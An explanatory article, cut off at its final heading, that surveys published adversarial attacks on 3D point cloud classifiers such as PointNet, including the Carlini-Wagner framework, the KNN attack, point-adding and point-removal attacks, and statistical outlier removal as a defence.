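# Geometry-aware and nearest-neighbour attacks on 3D point cloud classifiers

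## What is a point cloud classifier, and what counts as an attack on it?

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace the surface of an object or a scene. Laser scanners (LiDAR) and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and software can sample them from a computer-aided design (CAD) model. A point cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a point cloud as input and outputs one label, such as "chair" or "airplane". Self-driving cars, robots and indoor navigation systems rely on point clouds, so a wrong label can have physical consequences.

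An attacker can cause such wrong labels on purpose by making a small, calculated change to the positions of the points. The network can then output "table" for a chair, while a person looking at the same points still sees a chair. The changed set is called an adversarial point cloud. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) presented some of the first, and those early attacks tended to leave a few points visibly off the surface. Two later attacks were designed to prevent that. The KNN attack, from *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models* (Tsai, Yang and colleagues, 2020), keeps each point close to its neighbours. GeoA3 (Geometry-Aware Adversarial Attack), from *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019), also keeps the local curvature of the surface near its original value. Both use optimisation methods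 from attacks on images, but they need a different way to measure the size of a change, because this is harder to do for a loose set of points than for a picture.

### From a surface to 1,024 points

All three groups ran their experiments on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes, most of them man-made objects. The official split uses 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. Each model is a mesh, a surface made of flat faces. The attack literature adopted the sampling procedure from *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016), which draws 1,024 points at random from the faces, with larger faces receiving proportionally more, and then scales the result to fit a sphere of radius 1. A shift of 0.01 is therefore half a per cent of the sphere's diameter for every object.

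Some papers depart from the usual normalisation. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) scales its clouds into a unit cube, and Tsai and colleagues compute distances on clouds they have not normalised, so distances from different papers may not be comparable.

Sampling produces only a list of coordinates. The order of the list carries no information, so there are 1,024! ways to write down the same 1,024 points. The points don't lie on a grid, so a point's neighbours are whichever other points are nearby, whereas a pixel's neighbours are fixed. Xiang and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker unusual freedom, because an attacker can add a point anywhere in space but can't add a pixel to an image of fixed size.

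Point clouds also lack texture and shading, and Wen and colleagues argue that this changes what a person notices. Visible patterns in a photograph hide faint noise, but people judge the shape of a point cloud from depth and outline alone, so a single point off the surface looks like a spike. They draw on psychophysical studies of shape perception and an experiment in which visitors to an art gallery preferred gentle curves to sharp points. This evidence is indirect, since none of the experiments involved tampered point clouds, but the argument explains why Wen and colleagues distrust methods adapted from images.

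### How a network turns a set of points into one label

Most earlier researchers avoided the problem of order by converting the points into a 3D grid of small cubes, or into a series of pictures from different angles. PointNet, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2016, works on the raw coordinates. It first applies the same small neural network, $h$, to every point separately, which gives each point $K$ numbers called features. In the version they tested, $K$ is 1,024. PointNet then applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature in the cloud. A last group of layers, $\gamma$, turns those $K$ maxima into one score per class.

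$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma\left(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\right)$$

Softmax converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Because max-pooling takes the largest value in a set, the order of the points does not affect the output. Qi and colleagues compared this design with several others on ModelNet40. Accuracy was 87.1% with max-pooling, 83.8% with averaging, and 45.0% with an ordinary network on a sorted list of points. The full PointNet adds two small modules that bring the points and their features into a standard pose, which raises accuracy to 89.2%.

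Max-pooling lets some points have no effect on the output, which matters a good deal for attacks. For example, if three points have the feature values (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), the maxima are 0.7 and 0.9, and deleting the third point changes nothing because it supplies neither. The points that supply a maximum are called critical points, and there can be at most $K$ of them. Qi and colleagues prove that the output does not change as long as the critical points stay in the cloud and any extra points fall inside a larger region, the upper-bound shape. In their figures, the critical points roughly follow the skeleton of the object. The proof helps explain why PointNet copes well with missing data. When they deleted half of the points, accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which points to delete.

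Robustness to random deletion does not protect the network against an attacker. Random deletion mostly removes points that do not affect the output, or leaves a similar point nearby to fill in, but an attacker who can inspect the network can find the important ones. In the basic design without the pose modules, the gradient (the direction in which a small move changes the output fastest) is zero for every point that is not critical, so the attacker can use it to identify the points worth moving.

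A different kind of weakness in PointNet is that $h$ processes each point alone, so no feature describes where a point lies relative to its neighbours. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) chooses well-spread centre points, gathers the points within a fixed radius of each, and runs a small PointNet on each of these overlapping balls. It then repeats the procedure on the results, so its features cover larger and larger regions until one list of numbers describes the whole object.

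DGCNN, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and computes features from the point's position and its offset to each neighbour. After every layer, it recomputes the nearest neighbours using features instead of coordinates, so points on distant but similar parts, such as the wings of an aircraft, can become neighbours.

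### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example closely resembles a valid input, but someone has changed it on purpose so that a model mislabels it. Szegedy and co-workers first reported the effect for images in 2013. The definitions in use today follow *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Here $C(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to $x$, and $C^*(x)$ is the correct label. A targeted attack fixes a wrong label $t$ in advance and searches for a nearby $x'$ with $C(x') = t$. An untargeted attack accepts any nearby $x'$ with $C(x') \neq C^*(x)$.

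An untargeted attack on ModelNet40 can end in any of 39 wrong labels, so it is far easier than a targeted one, and the success rates of the two should not be compared directly. Targeted success rates also depend on how the target is chosen. Tsai and colleagues run their targeted attack once against the class that the network ranks second for the clean object, and once against a class picked at random from the other 38. Xiang and colleagues take 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes and attack each object towards each of the other nine classes, which gives 2,250 object-target pairs.

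The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack produces the wrong label the attacker wanted. Inputs the classifier already gets wrong are excluded because they would inflate the rate. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who can choose the easiest wrong label doesn't need to change the other 20% of inputs.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A transfer attack falls between the two. The attacker builds the adversarial example against a substitute model and then tries it on the real one, hoping that both make the same mistake. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*,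 Naderi and Bajić (2023) add a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and argue that this is realistic because an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute and transfer the result. Whether this works for point clouds has to be tested on point clouds, since results for images may not carry over.

An attacker can shift, add or drop points. Xiang and colleagues rule out dropping, to make sure the cloud still covers the object. The KNN attack and GeoA3 both shift points. They may move all 1,024, but they don't change the number of points.

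### The Carlini-Wagner framework

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack for images, to test a defence called defensive distillation that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on 100% of the images. It starts from the problem of finding the smallest change $\delta$ that produces the target label.

$$\min_\delta \; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t$$

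Here $D$ is some measure of distance. The condition on the right is the trouble. A label either flips or it does not, and gradient descent, which works by following slopes, gets no guidance from a condition like that. So the second step replaces the condition with a function $f$ that varies smoothly and drops to zero or below exactly when the attack has worked. Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates. The best ones produced changes about three times smaller than the worst, and the version they settled on compares logits:

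$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Suppose the logits for a chair are 8 for "chair", 5 for "table" and 3 for "sofa", and the target is "table". The loss is then 8 − 5 = 3, and it falls as the gap between the two logits narrows. With $\kappa = 0$ it stops at zero once they are equal, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the logit for "table" is higher by $\kappa$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, calls this function the margin loss. It treats the function as the only real difference from the earlier attack of Szegedy and co-workers, which used cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. An untargeted attack instead pushes the true class's logit below the highest logit among the other classes.

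The difference matters because the probability of the target class hardly changes near a clean input, so a loss built on probabilities needs a very large weight to get the search moving. A little further out, the probability changes steeply, and the same weight makes the loss overwhelm the distance term. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit instead rises almost linearly between the clean input and the adversarial one, so a single weight works for the whole path.

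With $f$ in hand, the third step folds both aims into one sum and minimises it by gradient descent:

$$\min_\delta \; D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

For images, an extra condition keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Xiang and colleagues' version for point clouds has no such condition and puts the weight on the distance term instead, minimising $f(x') + \lambda \cdot D(x, x')$. The two forms are equivalent, with $\lambda = 1/c$, so a large $c$ means a strong attack but a large $\lambda$ means a cautious one.

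The last step is to find the weight $\lambda$. If it is too small, the attack succeeds but changes the cloud too obviously, and if it is too large, the points hardly move and the label stays correct. The attacker therefore uses a binary search, running the whole optimisation with the $\lambda$ at the middle of an interval, then raising $\lambda$ if the attack succeeded or lowering it if it failed, and halving the interval each time. Xiang and colleagues use ten rounds and keep the successful cloud with the smallest distance. Carlini and Wagner use 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for a single image.

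Even then, the result is only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the network, because gradient descent may have settled in a local minimum and missed a smaller change. If the search finds nothing, the network may be robust, or the search may have been poor. The framework is ten years old, yet *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as a stronger, if slower, benchmark for defences than the one-step fast gradient sign method.

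### Measuring the change

The framework leaves $D$ open, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance matches human perception perfectly. For point clouds much depends on this choice. The simplest option is the L2 distance, which pairs each original point $p_i$ with its shifted copy $p'_i$:

$$D_{L_2}(P, P') = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - p'_i \rVert_2^2\right)^{1/2}$$

It needs that pairing, so it breaks down as soon as the attacker adds or drops a point. Two other distances do without it, because they match each point to whatever lies nearest in the other cloud. The Chamfer distance averages the squared gaps, and the Hausdorff distance takes the largest of them. In their one-way forms, from the adversarial cloud $P'$ to the original $P$, they are:

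$$D_C(P', P) = \frac{1}{|P'|} \sum_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \lVert p' - p \rVert_2^2 \qquad D_H(P', P) = \max_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \lVert p' - p \rVert_2^2$$

The conventions vary from paper to paper. Xiang and colleagues use both distances one way, since their point-adding attack leaves the original points in place. Tsai and colleagues state that the KNN attack uses the one-way Chamfer distance. GeoA3 uses a two-way Chamfer distance, with a second average from the original to the adversarial cloud, but a one-way Hausdorff distance. Naderi and Bajić define a two-way Chamfer distance that sums the gaps instead of averaging them, which makes it about a thousand times larger for a cloud of 1,024 points. Their Hausdorff formula runs from the original to the adversarial cloud, but their explanation describes the opposite direction.

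An attacker could alter a cloud of 1,024 points by moving a single point 0.3 straight off the surface. Alternatively, the attacker could move every point of the original cloud by 0.01, keeping each one nearest to its own original position.

| Change to the cloud | L2 distance | One-way Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves by 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
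| All 1,024 points move by 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The two clouds look very different. If 1,024 random points lie on a sphere of radius 1, the average distance between a point and its nearest neighbour is about 0.055. A shift of 0.01 is much smaller than that, and a shift of 0.3 is more than five times as large. Yet the Chamfer distance is nearly the same for both clouds. It is even slightly smaller for the one with the spike, because the spike's squared shift of 0.09 is divided by 1,024. The two-way version is worse, because it doubles the value for the cloud with the 0.01 shifts to 0.0002 and adds almost nothing for the one with the spike. Only the Hausdorff distance reflects the visible difference, with a value 900 times as large for the cloud with the spike.

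Like the Chamfer distance, the L2 distance can't distinguish a large shift of one point from a small shift of the whole surface. Xiang and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 0.3032 for their point-shifting attack, which could describe either case. Their point-adding results support the calculation, since clouds made under a Chamfer penalty had more obvious outliers than those made under a Hausdorff penalty. Wen and colleagues give the same reason for including both the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances in GeoA3.

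Adding the Hausdorff distance still leaves no measure of how a point lies relative to its neighbours in the same cloud. If every point moves outwards by 0.01, the object swells slightly and stays smooth. If each point instead moves by 0.01 either inwards or outwards at random, the surface becomes rough. All three distances give the same values for both changes, as long as every point stays nearest to its own original.

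### Statistical outlier removal

Stray points are conspicuous to software as well as to people. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) is a clean-up rule that Rusu and co-workers proposed for the errors of 3D scanners, and Zhou and colleagues turned it into a defence by running it on each cloud before the classifier. For every point $x_i$ it computes the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

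$$d_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{kNN}(x_i)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2$$

It then takes the mean $\bar d$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these $n$ values, and keeps a point only if

$$d_i < \bar d + \alpha \sigma$$

where the defender chooses $\alpha$. Say that $\bar d$ is 0.08, $\sigma$ is 0.02 and $\alpha$ is 1, so that the cut-off lies at 0.10. The point that moved by 0.3 now has no neighbour closer than roughly 0.3, and the rule deletes it. In the cloud where every point moved by 0.01, no distance between two points can have changed by more than 0.02, and most will have changed by less, so the rule deletes more or less what it would have deleted from the clean cloud.

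How well this works against real attacks has to be tested, but two properties follow from the rule itself. Each point is either deleted or kept, so an attacker cannot simply run gradient descent through this step, which Zhou and colleagues count as part of the rule's strength. The rule also needs neither the original cloud nor any knowledge of the classifier, so a defender can apply it to every incoming cloud.

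## How did the first attacks work, and why did they leave stray points?

By the end of 2018, researchers had attacked point cloud classifiers by moving, adding and removing points. Most of these attacks worked well against undefended networks, but moving and adding points often left outliers, or points visibly off the surface.

### Moving points

Xiang and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner framework to move points, with the L2 distance as the penalty. PointNet output the chosen wrong label for all 2,250 object-target pairs they tested. The mean L2 distance ranged from 0.0874 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.4674 for the hardest. They considered the changed clouds nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

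The shifts were very uneven, though. About 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, and most of the others moved by less than 0.03. In a cloud with the overall average L2 distance of 0.3032, the 80% that moved least account for at most 22% of the sum of squared shifts, and the remaining fifth account for the rest.

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, used faster attacks that don't need to search for a weight. Their fast gradient method calculates how the classification loss $J$ would change if each point moved, then takes one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. An iterative version takes ten steps and recalculates the gradient each time. In the simplest form, $\epsilon$ limits the L2 length of the step for the whole cloud $x$:

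$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2}$$

A point with a gradient ten times as large as another's moves ten times as far, and Liu and colleagues note that this can create outliers. They also tried giving each point $p$ a step of the same length, which doesn't create them:

$$p' = p + \epsilon \, \frac{\nabla_p J}{\lVert \nabla_p J \rVert_2}$$

Another of their attacks, adapted from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) on images, moves very few points. In each of ten rounds, it picks the most influential point and shifts each of its three coordinates by 0.5, moving the point a distance of 0.87.

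Liu and colleagues then looked for ways to make the changes less visible. One was to cap each point's shift at the average distance between nearest neighbours in the clean cloud. The other was to project the points back onto the mesh. Every point comes from one triangle of the CAD model. If $\vec n$ is the unit normal of that triangle (the direction perpendicular to it) and $t$ is one of its corners, the projection is

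$$p'_{\text{proj}} = p' - \vec n \,\big(\vec n \cdot (p' - t)\big)$$

The attack removes the part of a point's shift that leads off the plane of its triangle. If the point has moved past an edge of the triangle, the attack moves it back to that edge. Every point therefore ends up on the original surface, so the attack can only change how densely the points cover it.

The success rates below are for untargeted attacks on ModelNet40, unlike the targeted rates of Xiang and colleagues.

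| Attack (ten rounds each) | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for the whole cloud | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| Equal steps for all points | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| One limit for the whole cloud, each shift capped | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| One limit for the whole cloud, projected onto the mesh | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| JSMA, at most ten points moved | 56.4% | 9.8% |

Moving every point the same distance barely lowered the success rate here, so an untargeted attack doesn't need outliers to succeed. The rate fell more, from 74.2% to 64.5%, for PointNet on 16 classes that Liu and colleagues picked because their shapes are easy to tell apart.

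Projection reduced the success rate far more. A larger $\epsilon$ raised the rate on ModelNet40 only to between 30% and 40%, and on the 16 distinct classes projection fooled PointNet just 4.3% of the time. Some of its successes on ModelNet40 may therefore come from classes that even people confuse, such as chairs and stools. However, the method is stricter than necessary for keeping points on the surface, because each point has to stay inside its own triangle, and the triangles on curved parts of a CAD model are often tiny. The method also needs the mesh, which a scanner doesn't supply.

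### Adding points

Xiang and colleagues cannot try every possible position for an added point, so they start by placing copies of the object's critical points exactly on top of the originals. They then optimise the copies' positions and discard any copies that have hardly moved. With either a Chamfer or a Hausdorff penalty, this attack succeeded on all 2,250 pairs. On average, 51 added points ended up more than 0.01 from the object under the Chamfer penalty, and 88 under the Hausdorff penalty.

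They also tested a harder version in which the attacker may add only one, two or three compact clusters. To find good positions, they take eight objects from the target class and collect the 32 most important critical points of each. An algorithm called DBSCAN groups the points that lie close together, and the largest groups become the starting clusters, with 32 points each. The attack then minimises

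$$f(x') + \lambda \sum_i \big( D_{\text{far}}(S_i) + \mu \, D_C(S_0, S_i) \big)$$

where $f$ is the misclassification loss, $S_0$ is the original object and $S_i$ is an added cluster. $D_{\text{far}}$ is the largest distance between two points in the cluster, so this term keeps it small, while the Chamfer term $D_C$ keeps it near the object. In a variant, the attacker adds miniature airplanes of 64 points each, and an L2 penalty preserves their shape. The idea is that a person may accept a small ball or airplane as a separate object. Xiang and colleagues chose airplanes to imitate small drones hovering around the target.

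| Shapes added | Clusters, average | Clusters, hardest pair of classes | Airplanes, average | Airplanes, hardest pair of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 64.0% | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 80.0% | 97.3% | 56.0% |

Xiang and colleagues claim in their abstract a success rate above 99% for all targeted attacks, but attacks using miniature airplanes never reached that rate, and attacks using clusters reached it only with three clusters. A single cluster also had to be large, averaging 0.54 across in a sphere with a diameter of 2, compared with 0.18 for each of three clusters. Xiang and colleagues do not say how an attacker would add scattered points to a real scan. Few of their adversarial clouds of any kind fooled other networks.

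### Removing points

Deletion is awkward for gradient-based methods because a gradient describes the effect of a very small move, and a point can't be partly deleted. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018), Zheng, Chen and colleagues instead moved points towards the centre of the cloud, where a point carries little information about the shape. They tested this substitution on thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 points from one cloud and moving the same 100 points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of the pairs.

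They then give each point a saliency score:

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} \, r_i^{\,1+\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, $r_i$ is the distance from the point to the centre, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant set to 1. A point's score is positive if moving it inwards would raise the loss. The attack repeatedly deletes the five points with the highest scores. It recalculates all the scores after each round because a point's importance depends on which others remain.

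Deleting 200 of the 1,024 points in this way cut accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3% for PointNet, 58.5% for PointNet++ and 64.2% for DGCNN. When Zheng and colleagues deleted 200 points at random, PointNet still reached 87.7%. Deleting the critical points that supply the most maxima did less damage than using saliency scores, leaving PointNet at 58.1%, probably because a critical point often has a neighbour that can supply nearly the same value. The saliency scores tend to pick out a whole part of the object, such as the base of a lamp, leaving no such neighbour.

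Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) attacked the critical points directly in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*. Their algorithm, iterative salience occlusion, ranks the critical points and deletes them one by one, skipping any deletion that would make the network more confident in the correct label. It then recalculates the critical points, since each deletion can make another point critical. Once the network predicts the wrong label, the algorithm restores every point it can without making the prediction correct again.

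In clouds of 2,048 points, PointNet typically had 450 to 500 critical points. Wicker and Kwiatkowska ran the algorithm on 200 test objects from ModelNet40, with a five-second limit for each.

| Share of points removed | Accuracy, random removal | Accuracy, iterative salience occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 25% | 79.4% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 74.3% | 0% |

In one case, PointNet labelled a man in a winter coat as a plant after the algorithm deleted only 32 points. The attack was weaker on objects from a self-driving car's laser scans, where removing 25% of the points cut accuracy from 73.0% to 49.5%. The paper's best-known result, 0% accuracy after removing 6.5% of the input, applies to VoxNet, a network that converts the points into a 3D grid. Wicker and Kwiatkowska also prove that their algorithm finds the smallest possible deletion, but only if it tries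 deleting points in every order, which a five-second limit prevents.

Removal never creates outliers, because the remaining points stay on the surface. But it can change the shape so much that people misidentify the object too, as Zheng and colleagues report for some of their clouds. In such cases the network's answer is hardly an error. Wen and colleagues consider removal the least effective of the three approaches and more useful for studying which points matter. Removal is still a realistic test, because real scans often have gaps. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) applies a similar method to networks that locate cars and pedestrians, and lists occlusion, poorly reflecting objects and extreme weather as natural causes of missing points.

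### Why a few points end up far from the surface

To change PointNet's output, an attacker has to raise or lower some of the maxima that max-pooling keeps. Lowering a maximum is difficult because a nearby point usually has almost the same value, but a single point can raise one regardless of the other 1,023. An added point raises a maximum only if it lies outside the upper-bound shape. This favours moving a few points a long way.

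The gradients also contribute to the stray points. Liu and colleagues point out that max-pooling gives many points a zero gradient, so the attacker can't tell how to move them. Their measurements fit this explanation. When they moved points by a single equal step of 0.05, the average L2 distance was 1.2, which is the distance produced by moving about 576 points. More than 400 of the 1,024 points apparently stayed where they were.

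*Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that Kim and co-workers extended the Carlini-Wagner framework with a limit on how many points could change, and that the points their attack selected were almost identical to PointNet's critical points.

A suitable penalty could still prevent long shifts, but the L2 and Chamfer distances can be as small for one long shift as for many short ones. Changing the weight $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it scales both penalties by the same factor. Neither distance therefore steers the optimiser towards the short shifts, and max-pooling often leads it to the long one.

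When Xiang and colleagues added points to an object, the farthest ended up 0.42 from it under the Chamfer penalty, but only 0.18 under the Hausdorff penalty. In a cloud of at least 1,024 points, a point at a distance of 0.42 adds no more than 0.00017 to the Chamfer distance. The average Chamfer distance in that experiment was 0.00027, so a cloud with an average score could still contain such an obvious outlier.

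Wen and colleagues also attribute outliers to weak constraints, under which an attack moves a small share of the points too far. But they describe the point-moving attack of Xiang and colleagues as limiting each point's shift to a small $\epsilon$, which would largely prevent outliers. The formula that Xiang and colleagues give instead adds up the shifts of all the points in the cloud, so one point can account for much of the total.

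This attack depends heavily on its outliers. When Wen and colleagues used statistical outlier removal to delete 1% of the points, or about ten per cloud, its success rate fell from 100% to 1.42%. The drop can't be explained only by the clouds being fragile because the attack's loss stops pushing as soon as the label changes, since the rate was still only 3.21% with a loss that keeps pushing.

### Do people notice spikes more easily than noise?

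Wen and colleagues argue that a spike on a bare surface is easier to notice than faint noise in a photograph, partly because the spike changes the object's outline. They cite vision studies from 1996 to 2011 on the importance of outlines, and summarise them as showing that shading, texture and motion improve judgements of shape only slightly.

Their evidence that people are sensitive to sharp points is weaker. It comes from a Smithsonian magazine article, *Do Our Brains Find Certain Shapes More Attractive Than Others?*, about a 2010 experiment at the Walters Art Museum's *Beauty and the Brain* exhibition. According to The Week, visitors put on 3D glasses, looked at 25 computer-generated variations on a sculpture by Jean Arp, and noted which they liked best. The experiment measured taste, and people can like pointed shapes less without noticing them any faster. It is also limited as a study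 of taste, since Connor, the neuroscientist behind it, mentions in Science Friday's *Beauty and the Brain* that Alberto Giacometti's long, thin and pointy sculptures are also extremely popular.

Other vision research supports the argument better. In *Near Their Thresholds for Detection, Shapes Are Discriminated by the Angular Separation of Their Corners*, Dickinson, Bell and Badcock (2013) showed people slightly deformed circles. People could tell two patterns apart by the angle between the corners, even when the deformation was barely detectable. *The many facets of shape*, a review, concludes that people make large, systematic errors when judging the exact 3D dimensions of objects. Both findings fit the idea that people notice a sharp spike but not a gentle swelling, although neither involves point clouds.

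Naderi and Bajić, by contrast, suggest that changes to point clouds may be less obvious than changes to images, because people are less familiar with point clouds. Wicker and Kwiatkowska worry more about attacks that shift every point. They argue that changing only a few points is safer, because point clouds are hard to recognise even before an attack. Neither paper tests these claims on people.

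In a user study by Wen and colleagues, most participants found GeoA3's clouds closer to the originals than those of Xiang and colleagues. This is the most direct evidence that people notice outliers and rough patches. The study did not include photographs, so it can't show whether a spike in a point cloud is easier to notice than noise in an image.

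## How does the KNN attack keep points close to their neighbours?

The KNN attack targets neural networks, not k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by looking up the most similar training examples. The neighbours in its name are the points closest to a given point in the same cloud. Tsai and colleagues designed the attack to produce objects that a 3D printer could make, so the changed points still had to describe a closed surface. Software that builds a surface from points has trouble with a point far from all the others, and statistical outlier removal (SOR) tends to delete such a point. The attack therefore penalises points that lie far from their neighbours, and later papers named it after this penalty.

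### What the attack minimises

Tsai and colleagues start from the Carlini-Wagner framework and let the attack move any number of points. For an original cloud $x$ and a changed cloud $x'$, and with the weights they chose, the attack minimises

$$f(x') + 5\,D_C(x', x) + 3\,D_K(x')$$

Here $D_C$ is the one-way Chamfer distance from the changed cloud to the original, and $D_K$ is the new kNN term. The misclassification loss $f$ compares logits in the same way as Carlini and Wagner's attack, with $\kappa = 15$, so it keeps falling until the target's logit is 15 higher than that of any other class. After softmax, this margin makes the target more than three million times as probable as the next most probable class, which should help keep the cloud misclassified if its points later change slightly.

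The weights of 5 and 3 balance the two distances, but both terms are tiny compared with the loss. No point may move by more than 0.1, so the Chamfer distance can't exceed 0.01 and its term can't exceed 0.05, while the loss can fall by more than 15. The optimiser therefore reduces the total most by fooling the network, almost regardless of how much the distances grow. Once the lead reaches 15, the loss stops falling, and from then on the two penalties determine how the cloud changes. This may be why fixed weights were good enough here, whereas Xiang and colleagues had to search for theirs.

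### The kNN term

For each point $p$, the attack finds the $k$ nearest points in the changed cloud and averages the squared distances to them. This average is the point's kNN distance, $d_p$. The kNN term then averages these values over the $n$ points of the cloud, counting only those above a threshold:

$$D_K(x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p \in x'} w_p\, d_p \qquad d_p = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{q \in \mathrm{kNN}(p)} \lVert p - q \rVert_2^2$$

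The weight $w_p$ is 1 if $d_p$ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The paper doesn't give the value of $k$. Tsai and colleagues compare the term to total variation, a penalty that keeps images smooth by discouraging differences between adjacent pixels.

SOR uses a similar measure, but it averages the distances to a point's neighbours instead of their squares. If a point's neighbours all lie 0.04 away, SOR computes 0.04 and the kNN distance is 0.0016. For a stray point whose neighbours all lie 0.12 away, the values are 0.12 and 0.0144. The stray point is three times as far from its neighbours, but squaring makes its kNN distance nine times as large.

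The two measures can differ slightly when the neighbours lie at unequal distances. Neighbours at 0.02 and 0.10 have the same average distance as two neighbours at 0.06, but the kNN distance is 0.0052 for the uneven pair and 0.0036 for the even one. A point with a small kNN distance still can't have a large average distance, so SOR is unlikely to treat it as an outlier.

The attacker still can't run gradient descent through SOR, but the kNN term makes this unnecessary. Gradient descent on that term can shrink the distances between neighbouring points in advance, so SOR deletes few of them.

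The kNN term also distinguishes between changes that the Chamfer distance scores equally. Suppose that every point in a cloud of 1,024 is 0.04 from its neighbours. Moving one point 0.1 straight off the surface adds about 0.00001 to the Chamfer distance, and so does moving 100 scattered points by 0.01 each. But the kNN distance rises from 0.0016 to 0.0116 for the single point, and only to 0.0017 for each of the 100 points. With a suitable threshold, the kNN term penalises the large shift but not the small ones.

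### An ambiguous threshold

Tsai and colleagues state the threshold as $1.1 \times \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the kNN distances in the cloud. Taken literally, this threshold penalises ordinary points too. For example, if the kNN distances have a mean of 0.0016 and a standard deviation of 0.0006, the threshold is 0.00066, which is well below the mean.

| Reading of the threshold | Value | Typical point (0.0016) | Stray point (0.0144) |
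|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 standard deviations | 0.00066 | penalised | penalised |
| Mean plus 1.1 standard deviations | 0.00226 | not penalised | penalised |

The literal reading also means that the term would penalise every point of a perfectly even cloud, because more even spacing gives a smaller standard deviation and so a lower threshold. The term would pull all the points together instead of only bringing back the stray ones.

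Adding the mean makes more sense if the aim is to smooth out stray points, and it would match SOR. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives Zhou and colleagues' cut-off as the mean plus 1.1 standard deviations, so the 1.1 in the KNN attack may well come from there. This is only an inference, because Tsai and colleagues' paper twice gives the threshold as a multiple of $\sigma$ and never mentions the mean, and the instructions published with their code don't discuss the threshold. Anyone who rebuilds the attack from the paper has to decide whether to add the mean, and the choice affects how strongly the attack bunches points together.

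### Limits on each move

Two further rules restrict how each point may move. The first deals with moves into the object. A laser scanner records only outer surfaces, so a point inside a car body would not appear in a real scan, and it would not help to build a surface either. The attack checks the direction of each shift $\delta$ against the normal $N$, a vector of length 1 that points straight out of the surface. If $N \cdot \delta$ is negative, the shift leads inwards. The attack then either cancels it or keeps only the part that runs along the surface:

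$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta - (N \cdot \delta)\,N$$

For example, if the normal is (0, 0, 1), a shift of (0.03, 0, −0.04) moves the point inwards. The attack either replaces this shift with (0, 0, 0) or projects it to (0.03, 0, 0). A shift of (0.03, 0, 0.04) moves the point outwards, so the attack leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues' projection removes movement off the surface in both directions, but this rule still lets points rise above the surface. Tsai and colleagues concede that the rule doesn't work perfectly on irregular shapes.

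The other rule caps the length of each shift at 0.1. The attack scales down any longer shift without changing its direction, so (0.12, 0, 0.16), which has length 0.2, becomes (0.06, 0, 0.08). The cap alone would not prevent outliers, since 0.1 is almost twice the average gap of 0.055 between nearest neighbours on a sphere of radius 1.

### A new random subset at every step

Tsai and colleagues sample 10,000 points from each object and feed the network a new random subset of 1,024 or 2,048 at every optimisation step, whereas earlier attacks optimised one fixed set of points. They compute the kNN distances only within each subset, so the penalty applies at the point density the network receives.

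With subsets of 1,024 points, each point is used in only about one step in ten. An attack that relied on a single stray point would fail in the other nine, because the point would be missing. The optimiser therefore has to spread the change over many points, so that almost any subset produces the wrong label. This should also make the result depend less on exactly which points a scanner records.

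### Success against PointNet++

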